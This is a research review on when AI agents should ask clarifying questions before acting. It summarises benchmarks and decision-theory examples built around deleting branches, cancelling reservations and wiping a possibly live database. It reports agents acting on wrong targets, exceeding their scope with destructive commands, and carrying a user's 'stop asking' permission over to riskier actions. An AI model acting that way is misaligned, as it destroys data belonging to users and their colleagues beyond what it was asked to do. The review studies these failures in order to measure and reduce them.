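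Suppose an assumption in a report has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a new run takes 15 minutes. If the reader always notices a wrong assumption, stating the assumption loses 3 minutes on average, compared with 25 for asking. If the reader misses half of the wrong assumptions and each miss loses 200 minutes, the average rises to 21.5, which is barely better than asking. A stated assumption is therefore most useful when it is easy to see, for example in the first line of the report instead of a note at the end.

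### Actions that the user cannot correct

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of asking before acting with the value of acting, hearing the user's correction and acting again. Acting first can be the better choice because it takes no extra effort when the guess is right, and the user's correction supplies the missing fact when it is wrong.

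This works only if the second action can repair the first. If an agent wipes shop_staging and only then states its assumption, the expected loss is still 180 minutes. Stating the assumption just before the deletion helps only if the agent waits for a reply, which amounts to asking a question.

An agent can give the user time to object by making the action reversible. It could move the backup folder to another location, say that it assumes nobody needs it, and delete it after a week if nobody objects. The assumption could still be wrong, because the user may not have read the message, or nobody may have needed the folder that week. The waiting period has to be long enough for anyone who uses the folder to need it.

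The agent also has to check that it can undo the step. In the worked example, asking becomes the better choice if the snapshot fails to restore more than about 7.5% of the time, so the agent should test that it restores. The incidents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club also showed that a saved copy protects against a mistaken deletion only if the same command can't delete it too, so the agent should store the snapshot elsewhere.

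Some actions can't be made reversible. An agent can't take back an email to customers or an access token it has published, because other people may already have read or copied it. Restoring a snapshot of the system doesn't help, since the harm happens outside the system. When such an action depends on a fact that only a person knows, the agent has to ask first or not act.

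## How agents act when the target or the danger is unclear

By the reasoning above, an agent should ask more readily when it is unsure what to act on, especially if a mistake would do a lot of harm. ToolEmu (Ruan and colleagues, 2024), an early test of how agents handle incomplete instructions, used a language model to imitate the tools and took account of whether agents asked. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced UnderSpecBench, which ran real programs where possible and separately varied how clearly a request named its target and how much damage a mistake could do.

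### How UnderSpecBench works

UnderSpecBench has 69 tasks from the everyday work of running software, such as deleting old branches, undoing a faulty release or silencing an alert. Each is a simplified version of a real operation, based on a documented incident, a published security flaw or a tool's manual. For example, the tasks that involve destroying data draw on GitLab's accidental deletion of its production database in 2017.

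Each task comes in 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wordings combine four levels of intent, four of target and two of blast radius. The intent ranges from a fully specified action to a vague one, and the vaguer wordings also hint that the system is in production. The target ranges from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several objects. The blast radius is either contained or extends to a shared or production system where a mistake affects other people and nobody can undo it.

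The 32 versions of each task differ only in the wording of the request. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, so any consistent difference in behavior comes from the wording. The agents worked in sealed containers with real copies of Git and other light tools, and with imitations of services too large to install. Ji and colleagues turned confirmation off, so the agents could run any command without approval.

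After each run, a program compared the environment with its earlier state to check whether the agent performed the intended action on the intended target, whether it changed anything else, and whether it exceeded the necessary scope, for example by using a more destructive command than the task required. A run is a "safe success" if the agent performed the intended action and did nothing more. An agent that acted on a wrong target or exceeded the scope crossed a boundary, even if it also completed the task.

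When the agent changed nothing, a language model classified its final message as a question, a refusal or a deferral. A deferral is a plan, an analysis or a trial run that leaves the task undone. A human reviewer agreed with 85 of 100 labels.

One of the tasks is to delete a stale branch. In an invented example, suppose a repository contains two old branches, the user's login-test and a colleague's partner-api. In the clearest version, the user might write "Delete the branch login-test from my practice repository." If the target were unclear, the user might write "Delete the old one." In a version where a mistake could do more damage, the user would say that the branch is in the repository from which the whole team releases its software.

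If the agent deletes only login-test, the run counts as a safe success. If it deletes partner-api instead, it hits a wrong target and exceeds its scope, because that branch belongs to someone else. If it deletes both branches, the user gets the intended result, but the agent still crosses a boundary. If it lists the two branches and asks which one the user means, the run counts as a question. Nobody replies to these questions, so an agent that always asked would never achieve a safe success. The safe success rates below therefore cover only the runs in which the agent acted.

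### Unclear targets and larger blast radii

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness. Depending on the combination, the agent crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. The table shows the effect of the wording, using combined results for all the agents. The last three columns are shares of the runs in which the agent acted, and a run can count under both "wrong target" and "exceeded scope".

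| Change in wording | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Exceeded scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, from exact to least clear | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent, from exact to least clear | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Blast radius, from contained to shared | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

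Agents acted somewhat less often when the target was unclear, but when they acted they crossed boundaries more often, and the overall rate of crossings rose. Crossings occurred in about 23% of all runs with an exact target and about 54% with the least clear one, counting runs in which the agent did nothing. Ji and colleagues found logs in which agents inferred a plausible target from the surrounding files and acted on it without checking.

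Vague intent did less harm than an unclear target. If only one object fits the request, an agent can often work out what the user wants done to it. But if the user asks it to delete "the old one" and there are two old branches, the agent knows the user wants a deletion but not which branch to delete.

The blast radius barely changed how often the agents acted. The combined figures give extra weight to DeepSeek-V4, which acted about 83% of the time either way. Of the other four combinations, three acted 3 to 5 percentage points less often on shared systems, and one acted slightly more often. Refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 running in Claude Code asked questions in 42.0% of runs with a contained blast radius and 47.1% with a larger one. Ji and colleagues call the question rate flat, though this may be a small real increase.

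The tasks also differed in how far a mistake could spread. Agents exceeded their scope in 14% to 38% of runs on tasks that change a single object, such as a branch or a build file, compared with 60% for deployment and traffic control and 77% for infrastructure and monitoring. The 77% figure is less precise because it covers few tasks. Many services may share a setting on these systems, so an agent trying to silence one test alert might change a rule that also controls alerts for customers. To avoid this, the agent would have to notice that the rule is shared, whether or not the request mentions production.

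### Danger without an obvious question

Ji and colleagues think that agents ask questions when the target is unclear because they can see the candidates and ask which one the user means. When the blast radius is larger, an agent can see that a mistake would be serious, but this doesn't identify a missing fact it could ask about.

Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but the pattern for intent was less regular. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level, then 33.9%, 63.1% and 49.6% as the intent became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that at the vaguest level the agent could no longer identify anything specific to ask about. The vaguer requests also hinted at production, so part of the rise to 63.1% may have been a response to danger.

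A larger blast radius should matter most when the target is unclear. Suppose, as before, that a question takes 25 minutes of people's time. If two branches are equally likely to be the right one and a wrong deletion loses 10 minutes, guessing loses 5 minutes on average, so the agent should guess. If a wrong deletion loses 600 minutes, guessing loses 300 on average, so the agent should ask. But if the request names the branch exactly and the chance of a mistake is 0.1%, acting loses only 0.6 minutes on average even when a wrong deletion loses 600, so the agent should act without asking. The averages for blast radius combine clear and unclear targets, so they could hide this effect.

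People seem to weigh questions this way. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) predicted that uncertainty would affect people's decisions most when a wrong action would have serious consequences. Their model uses expected regret, which is essentially the value of information. In two experiments, people tended to ask in proportion to the risk of a substantial loss.

The shop_staging example doesn't fit neatly into Ji and colleagues' account. The request to wipe the database names the exact target, states the action clearly and does not mention production, so it resembles the clearest and apparently safest prompts in UnderSpecBench, where agents have the least reason to hesitate. But the agent doesn't know the blast radius, which depends on whether customers use the database. Here the danger does correspond to a missing fact, and the user could answer "Does any customer-facing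 service still use shop_staging?" as easily as a question about which branch to delete.

An agent choosing between branches can list both of them, but an agent using shop_staging may see no tool output suggesting that the database is live. If agents ask mainly when they can see competing possibilities, they will often fail to ask about the database, even though asking would be useful.

### Testing what the agent can see

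*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by keeping the request fixed and changing what a search returned. In one of its 16 tasks, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, which the agent cannot undo. Two reservations match that name. In some versions the search returns both, and in others it returns only one, with varying signs that another exists.

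The table shows how often agents acted across the 16 tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with the search's limit stated in the tool description | 84% | 38–81% |
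| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Of the 36 earlier agents, 23 still acted in more than half of their runs when a count of two showed that another reservation existed. Only six did so when the search returned both records. This supports the idea that seeing the candidates matters more than knowing that information is missing. When the search gave a count, the newest models always opened the second record and then did not act. UnderSpecBench's results for unclear targets are therefore probably out of date for the best models, at least when the tools reveal that there are several candidates.

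When there was no sign of a second record, the newest models acted almost as often as when there was only one. Zhao and colleagues don't treat this as a clear mistake, because the tool's description implied that the search returned every match. The newest models varied most when the description stated the search's limit, from 38% to 81%, and did much better when a note in the search result itself mentioned it. Checking who uses a database is more like the case where the description states the limit, because PostgreSQL's list of connections shows only current ones, and an agent has to know this from the manual or its training.

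Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what any agent can do. If everything the agent is allowed to read looks the same in two situations, it must be equally likely to act before asking in both. For the database, this means:

P(wipe before asking | live) = P(wipe before asking | unused)

If the agent cannot tell live databases from unused ones, it cannot be more careful with only the live ones. A general warning in the prompt may make it wipe fewer databases without asking, but the reduction will be the same for both kinds. To protect the live databases, the agent has to ask about unused ones too.

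In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave agents a sign of danger but did not suggest a question to ask. In one task, a user asks the agent to deactivate Maria Gonzalez's account, and the record may show that the account is assigned to a project. In some versions, the user says that the account has no projects. The averages below cover 16 similar tasks and the 27 earlier agents that reliably acted when the user's statement was true.

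| Request | Acted when nothing depended on the record | Acted when something did |
|---|---|---|
| The user says nothing about it | 83% | 67% |
| The user says that nothing depends on it | 95% | 28% |

The sign that something depended on the record reduced action by only 16 points, but by 67 points when it also contradicted what the user had said. This fits Ji and colleagues' account, since a contradiction gives the agent something specific to raise. But the agents that acted when the user had made no such statement were not always wrong, because someone may want to deactivate an account even though it has projects.

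Users are unlikely to say "this database has no customers" every time they ask an agent to delete one. An agent could get a similar benefit by writing down what its action assumes, such as "no service uses shop_staging", and then looking for evidence against it. This wouldn't help if every check found nothing, but the agent would at least have an assumption to ask the user about.

Agents do respond to some information about danger. When Zhao and colleagues told 13 of the earlier agents that they could undo the action, those that had held back acted more often. But 11 of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count of two told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs. An action that can be undone is safer if the user knows it may need undoing.

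*The Memory Trap* (2026) examines whether agents remain careful when the stakes rise. Agents first did small coding jobs, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and the user objected when they asked for confirmation. The agents saved a note about the objection and then faced more serious tasks, in which inspecting the environment would reveal a reason to ask. A language model rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the small jobs and 9 for the serious tasks. The paper concludes that agents overgeneralize from harmless interactions. For example, an agent whose user said to stop asking about temporary files might later apply that permission to a database.

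### Which agents asked

In UnderSpecBench, agents asked a question in between 1.7% and 44.5% of runs. The rows in the table do not add up to 100%, partly because the table leaves out refusals.

| Harness and model | Acted | Crossed a boundary when acting | Asked | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 58.5% | 38.3% | 10.4% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 56.0% | 10.5% | 25.7% |
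| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 83.0% | 55.8% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 55.8% | 44.5% | 7.0% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 67.8% | 31.8% | 18.6% |

Within OpenCode, an open-source harness, how often agents asked questions depended heavily on the model. The rate also varied by harness, with Codex-5.1-mini asking three times as often in OpenAI's Codex as in OpenCode. In OpenCode, it more often stopped with a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness made asking a more obvious option, but they did not test this by adding a question tool to OpenCode.

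Asking more often did not make the agents safer when they did act. DeepSeek-V4 almost never asked and Haiku in Claude Code asked in nearly half its runs, but each crossed a boundary in 55.8% of the runs in which it acted. This is surprising because Haiku held back more when the target was unclear, which should have left it with easier cases, though it may have made more mistakes than DeepSeek on those. Across all runs, Haiku crossed a boundary less often than DeepSeek (27% compared with 46%), but it also had fewer safe successes (21% compared with 37%) because nobody answered its questions.

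These models are now well behind the best available, and Haiku and Codex-5.1-mini were already small models when Ji and colleagues tested them. A user might also have stopped some of the mistakes if confirmation had been turned on. The rates therefore don't predict how often a current agent would damage a company's systems, particularly an agent as cautious about visible candidates as the newest models Zhao and colleagues tested.

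### Unstated constraints and the gain from asking

AM-Bench, the test in which agents carried on normally without knowing a constraint, also estimates how much asking could help. Huang and colleagues wrote versions of its 48 tasks that removed the goal, context or constraints, and others that left each of these ambiguous. They ran every version three times with each combination of five models (two from DeepSeek, two versions of GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3) and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Full success means the agent completed the task and obeyed every constraint in the full instructions, including any it never saw.

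| Instructions | Completed | Full success | Asked | Estimated full success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
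| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Agents asked most often when they had no goal. They asked least often when they had no constraints, probably because they could finish the work without them. When the context was ambiguous, agents used 69% more tokens than with full instructions, probably because many kept searching and comparing possible sources.

The score of zero for missing constraints overstates how badly the agents did. In one task, the agent has to find three times for a meeting and draft an invitation. The full instructions forbid it from opening a protected profile and a validation packet, and the tool descriptions warn that both contain private material. The version with missing constraints removes the ban and the warnings, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful." An agent that follows this instruction by opening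 either file fails the test.

None of the 2,880 runs with missing constraints fully succeeded. This shows that agents do not obey rules they have no way of knowing and rarely ask whether such rules exist, not that they ignore rules they know about. When the constraints were ambiguous because only part of the warning remained, agents obeyed the rules in 46.6% of runs.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench. Instead, Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened with an answer:

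estimated success = average of [(1 − C) × J + C × F]

C is 1 if the agent asked a question in that run and 0 if it didn't. J is 1 if the run fully succeeded and 0 otherwise. F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the same task with full instructions. A run's score is therefore J if the agent didn't ask a question and F if it did.

When constraints were missing, no run succeeded, and the agents asked a question in 4.9% of runs. The matching success rate with full instructions was 64.8%, so the estimated gain from answering those questions is 0.049 × 0.648, or about 3.2%. If the agents had asked in every run, the same formula would give 76.5%. The estimated gain is small because the agents seldom asked, so it is weak evidence of how much an answer would help.

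The estimate assumes that one question gets the agent everything missing from the instructions and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. In Ambig-SWE, agents that got answers still solved fewer problems than they did with the original reports. The assumption is especially optimistic for missing constraints, because an agent that asks about time zones won't necessarily learn that it must not open the validation packet. The formula also treats any violation before the question as if it hadn't happened, although a later answer can't undo the exposure of a secret. And because the formula leaves out the user's time, it can't show whether asking was worthwhile.

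Question rates again depended on the combination of model and harness. Across the six altered versions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in the NullClaw harness but only 3.0% in OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%). A developer who changes either the model or the harness therefore needs to measure the question rate again.

### Facts hidden in the system

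UnderSpecBench and AM-Bench mainly change what the agent is told. UnderSpecBench keeps the environment the same and rewords the request, while AM-Bench also edits guidance and some of the information from the tools. In the live-database example, however, the request may be as complete as the user can make it, because the user may not know that a billing service still reads the tables.

The difference is greatest for the blast radius. In UnderSpecBench, the agent is told that a system is shared or in production, and the benchmark measures whether it becomes more careful. An agent working on shop_staging has to suspect this from weak evidence, such as a few recent rows. An agent that becomes more careful when it sees the word "production" might still wipe shop_staging without asking, while one that ignores the word in a precise request might ask about shop_staging if it noticed that its checks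 were inconclusive.

AgentAbstain, a test of paired tasks by Liu and colleagues, partly hides the relevant facts in the system. In 97 of its 263 pairs, the agent can discover the reason to stop only by using its tools. In one task, a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a slide deck. The file's data lists the version as 2024, but the company's registry lists 2025. The agent has to compare the two and explicitly refuse or ask, since just stopping doesn't count. But the agent can retrieve both dates with its tools and see evidence of a problem, whereas there may be no such evidence that a database is live.

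Zhao and colleagues tested a similar ambiguity by adding a customer to an existing test of shop agents. The new customer had the same name and zip code as the person making the request and appeared first in the search results. Earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Zhao and colleagues then changed the lookup to require a matching street before returning an account. This kept task completion close to its level without the added customer, as long as the user knew the street and gave it truthfully. The user in that test could identify the right account, but a person asking an agent to wipe shop_staging may have to consult a colleague.

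## Choosing the question and relying on the answer

An agent that decides to ask still has to choose a question that will get it the missing fact, ask someone who knows it, and decide how much to rely on the reply.

### What makes a question useful

Before wiping the shop_staging database, an agent would do much better to ask the engineer "Does any customer-facing service still use shop_staging?" than "Is there anything else I should know?" The first question names one object and asks for something that an engineer who runs the service probably knows. The agent will leave the database alone after a "yes" and wipe it after a "no". To answer the open-ended question, the engineer would have to guess what the agent is about to do and which of the many things they know about the company's systems might matter. Asking who created the database also names an object, but the answer wouldn't change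 whether the agent wipes it, though it might tell the agent whom to ask next.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives an example of a vague question and a specific one. A user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward, a past loss that can reduce later taxes, and the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. One agent asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated that they meant the operating loss carryforward, and the agent gave a wrong figure. Another agent asked which period the user meant, learned that it was the end of 2019, and answered correctly.

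A question can also include what the agent already knows and what it plans to do. *Ask on Demand* (2026) uses this form for questions between agents. Each request states which fact is missing, the relevant observations (kept separate from assumptions), and the decision that depends on the answer. For the database, the agent could write: "Does any customer-facing service still use shop_staging? I can see only the nightly backup connecting to it. If nothing else uses it, I will wipe it today." The engineer can then correct a wrong observation and knows that a careless answer could destroy data.

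### The Ask2Decide planning tasks

An agent can ask a specific question only if it knows which object to ask about. Tang and colleagues test this with Ask2Decide, their set of 43 planning tasks. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records, such as addresses, distances and vehicle capacities. It can question an operator who has the missing facts, and it can run a solver, a program that calculates the best plan under given rules. The operator can send up to 15 messages. If the operator rejects the first plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

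The operator answers only questions about a specific object. An agent that asks "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" learns the deadline, but one that asks "Any other constraints?" learns nothing. Without this rule, an agent could collect every fact with one broad question. Li and colleagues trained agents with a similarly strict simulated user, which refused to answer questions such as "Is there any additional information?"

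Tang and colleagues sort the hidden facts by why the records lack them.

| Why the records lack the fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody wrote it down | The vans hold at most 60 crates |
| There has been an accident | A truck broke down this morning |
| New information has arrived | A flight has a tailwind and will land at 08:15 |
| A system update is not in the records yet | A power plant may now change its output by at most 20 MW an hour |
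| Someone made an error in the records | The records list a carer for checks the carer may no longer do |

The reason for an answer helps the agent estimate roughly how long it will stay true. The vans will probably still hold 60 crates next month, but the truck may be back on the road tomorrow.

Many of the hidden facts have a "twin", a fact of the same form about another object that doesn't affect the best plan. An agent that asks about everything will learn both facts, while an agent that works out what its plan depends on should learn the twin less often.

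### Minimax regret

To label each fact, Tang and colleagues calculate how much an agent could lose by not knowing it. They first define the loss of a plan x under a set of conditions θ, written ℓ(x; θ). The loss is 1 if nobody could carry out the plan under those conditions. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The regret of a hidden fact h is then:

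regret(h) = minₓ max{ℓ(x; θ without h), ℓ(x; θ with h)}

A plan's worst-case loss is the larger of its losses if the fact holds and if it doesn't. The formula gives the plan with the smallest worst-case loss, and that loss is called the minimax regret. If the minimax regret is zero, one plan is best whether or not the fact holds, so asking about the fact cannot improve the decision.

In the dial-a-ride task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 today instead of the recorded 11:40. A plan that misses the earlier deadline has a loss of 1 if that deadline holds. A plan that returns the vehicle by 10:00 meets either deadline, but is 35.3% longer than necessary if the deadline is 11:40. No plan has a better worst case, so the regret is 0.353. Vehicle 2 also has an unrecorded deadline, 10:40, but the best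 plan already meets it. The regret for this deadline is therefore zero, which makes it the twin of vehicle 1's deadline.

The regret also depends on what else the agent knows. The regret for vehicle 1's deadline falls to 0.007 once the agent has learned all the other hidden facts. The regret for a rule that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes rises from zero when the agent has only the records to 0.141 when it knows everything else. An agent should therefore reconsider what to ask after each answer instead of working through a fixed list.

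A fact can also affect the result without affecting the decision. In a candy-blending task, the price of glucose syrup has changed since it was recorded. The best possible profit is $2,800 at today's price and would be $3,250 at the recorded price, but the best blend is the same at both prices, so the agent loses nothing by not asking about the change.

Minimax regret can also choose between actions. In the shop_staging example, wiping a live database loses 6,000 minutes, when the best choice would have lost 60, so its worst-case regret is 5,940 minutes. The worst-case regret is 60 minutes for leaving the job undone, 70 for taking a snapshot first, and 25 for asking. Minimax regret therefore favors asking, whereas expected loss favored the snapshot at a 3% chance that the database was live. Because minimax regret ignores probabilities, it protects against a bad estimate of that chance, but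 it would recommend asking even if the chance were one in a million.

An agent can't calculate these labels exactly while it works, but it can try out possible answers. For example, it can plan the rides again with vehicle 1 due back an hour earlier. If the route changes, the deadline is worth asking about. Tang and colleagues suggest using a solver to rank questions by regret, but they have not tested this.

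### Which facts agents asked about

Four models attempted all 43 tasks with a simulated operator. Their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks when they had to ask for the hidden facts, and on 5% to 28% when they received every fact at the start. The table shows each model's average loss in both conditions and the share of facts it learned before submitting its first plan.

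| Model | Questions per task | Loss, had to ask | Loss, given the facts | Facts that mattered | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

Most of the loss came from missing information, because the models planned much better when they had that information. They learned the facts that mattered only slightly more often than they learned the twins. On 17 larger tasks, this preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on these, but learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

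After up to two revisions, the average loss fell to between 0.42 and 0.62. GLM-5.3 Flash improved from 0.98 to 0.62 although it had asked almost nothing, because a model learns from a rejection that something is wrong with its plan and may learn what. Tang and colleagues therefore judge how well a model asks by its first plan. The first plan is also the better measure for an agent about to delete something, since it won't get a second attempt.

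### What people leave out of their answers

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. After a wrong plan, 43% of these people's replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without giving the fact needed to correct it. A default simulated operator, a language model with the same facts and a simple prompt, did this in 7% of its replies.

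The participants weren't experts in the work, but they could see the hidden facts and whether each plan would succeed. They still left facts out, perhaps because they assumed that "no, that doesn't work" was enough or didn't want to type more. The study can't show how often real dispatchers would do the same, or how often they would forget a fact or get it wrong.

When a user rejects a plan without giving a reason, the agent should ask a narrower question. If an engineer replies "not that one" to a plan to wipe shop_staging, the agent still doesn't know whether customers use the database, whether it holds a backup, or whether the engineer just wants to wait until Monday. Without knowing the reason, the agent might wipe another database with the same problem.

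### Simulated users who know and tell everything

In most of the tests described so far, including HiL-Bench, an agent that asked the right question always got the full answer. These tests can show whether an agent finds a gap and asks about it, but not whether it would notice an incomplete answer and follow up.

*Ambig-DS* (2026), a test of data-science agents, acknowledges that its simulated user, who is always available and truthful, overstates the help an agent would get from real colleagues, and that allowing only one question understates what a longer conversation could recover. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real people and concluded that the simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. One simulator included 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers, per message, while people included 2.6.

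It is less clear how much this inflates scores. Tang and colleagues used their recorded sessions to build a more realistic operator, which left out the correcting fact in 48% of its replies to wrong plans. They then ran DeepSeek on 24 tasks with each operator. With the default operator, its first plan was unworkable on 14 tasks and its final plan on 3. With the realistic one, these counts rose to 16 and 4, but the final plan was also optimal on more tasks (20, compared with 17). These differences could be due to chance, since the test used one model and one run per task. In the human sessions, the final plan was unworkable about as often as with the default operator (7.6% compared with 6.1%). These agents could try again after a rejection, which probably limited the harm from incomplete answers.

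Some newer simulated users are difficult in other ways. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains one to give incomplete answers, change requirements and refuse to clarify, and *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) gives them limited knowledge and lets them decline to answer. Neither approach by itself produces a user who is confident but wrong, which is more dangerous when an agent is about to delete something.

### Users who are mistaken

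The earlier agents that Zhao and colleagues tested usually did not proceed when a record contradicted the user's statement that an account had no projects. The newest models never acted on such a false statement, and in most runs they checked it by opening the records behind the project count.

Earlier agents did worse when the false statement was about a different record, as in the task with two reservations for Sophia Silva. When the search showed one reservation but a count of two, 18 agents canceled the visible one in 65% of runs, averaged over similar tasks. When the user added that there was only one reservation, the rate rose to 78%, although the count contradicted the user. The researchers suggest that these agents checked a user's statement against the record they were about to change, but accepted statements about other records without checking. A statement that no service uses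 shop_staging is like a statement about another record, because any evidence against it would be in the services' settings, not in the database.

Developers often give coding agents an incomplete or mistaken account of a problem. In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied 13,530 sessions in which developers used a commercial coding assistant to change code. In 19% of sessions, the developer began with a clear description of the problem and a correct idea of its cause, while in 53% the description was clear but suggested no cause. They then compared a simulated user who was always clear and correct with one who was sometimes vague or wrong about the cause, for example blaming a template for a fault in the time zone conversion.

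GPT-6 Astra scored 0.66 with the ideal user and 0.58 with the realistic one, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards fixing the problem in fewer turns. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.69 to 0.67, and Kimi K3 improved from 0.43 to 0.47. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of vague descriptions from that of wrong ones. Coding agents can also run tests to find out that the user was wrong, whereas an agent that wipes a database because of what the user said finds out only after the data is gone.

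### An experiment with unreliable answers

In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot that can question a person whose answers are sometimes unhelpful or wrong. The robot's arm fails to find or hold an object, and a model that can read images has to identify the cause, such as a weak grip or a heavy object, because each cause needs a different repair. The model can act on its own diagnosis or first ask the scripted person one question. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply such as "hard to say from here" 15% of the time, and names a wrong cause 5% of the time.

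A correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong repair followed by the correct one costs 11, and a question costs 3. If p is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are:

acting = p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 10p

asking = 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

Asking has the lower expected loss when p, the robot's probability of being right without asking, is below about 0.59. If the person always answered correctly, the loss from asking would be 4 units, and asking would be better whenever p was below 0.70. Unreliable answers therefore make asking less attractive, but a robot that is right only 40% of the time should still ask.

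Using only camera images, six small open models did no better than always naming the most common cause. Accuracy after asking a question could be measured for four of them. When those four asked, they were right 70% to 81% of the time, about as often as the person who answered. They could hardly do better, because they had little evidence of their own to check the reply against.

The wording of the reply also affected accuracy. The scripted person normally used nearly the same words as the model's list of causes. When the person described the problem more naturally, as in "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", one model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and another's from 77% to 48%, while the other two models' accuracy changed little. Larger models would probably understand such replies better, but an agent can avoid the problem by telling the user how it understood the reply before it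 acts.

The two models examined most closely usually asked the person to confirm the cause the model already favored, and never asked an open question such as "what went wrong?" The experiment can't show whether this did any harm, since the replies didn't depend on the question. In practice, a question like "shop_staging isn't in use, right?" makes it easy for a busy engineer to agree without checking.

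### Combining an answer with other evidence

An agent that has evidence of its own should combine it with the reply. In the earlier example, an engineer called a live database a test database 5% of the time. Suppose the engineer never makes the opposite mistake. If the agent thought there was a 3% chance that shop_staging was live, a reply that it is unused lowers this to:

0.03 × 0.05 ÷ (0.03 × 0.05 + 0.97) ≈ 0.15%

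At that level, wiping the database has an expected loss of about 9 minutes. But if the agent had seen a connection from a web server and put the chance at 50%, the same reply would lower it only to about 4.8%, and wiping would have an expected loss of 286 minutes. In that case, the agent should mention the connection and ask what it is, or at least take a snapshot before wiping.

Sometimes the user can't supply the fact the agent needs. In many conversations in Zhao and colleagues' test of shop agents, the user knew only a name and zip code that two customers shared. The two newest models in the test changed the wrong account 14 times after raising a doubt about it. None of these changes followed an answer that identified the right account. In ten cases, the agent had asked the user and went ahead even though the answer could not settle which account was right.

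### Asking the user to look

A user who doesn't know a fact may still be able to check it. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation. An agent working for a phone company can see customer accounts and change their settings, but it can't see the customer's phone. The simulated user can inspect and operate the phone with 30 tools, for example to read the status bar or turn off airplane mode. The agent has to work out what to check and explain it to the user.

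Each of the 114 tasks combines several faults, such as airplane mode being on and roaming being off. A program checks at the end whether the phone works. Some simulated users are comfortable with technology. Others play a retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms and shares information only when asked. Agents generally did worse with the librarian.

To measure how much harder it is to work through another person, the researchers also let the agent control the phone directly. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide the user, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. When guiding the user, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%.

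Current models have nearly solved this test. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom* lists JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at 99.1%, and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. Agents can therefore reliably guide a cooperative user through checks on a familiar device. But the phone's state largely determines what the simulated user reports. The researchers reviewed 50 conversations and found that the simulated user made a mistake in 16% of them and a mistake that prevented success in 6%.

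Real users may describe what they see less accurately. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes a failure in which the user gives an imprecise account of a device and the agent accepts it instead of checking with an available diagnostic tool.

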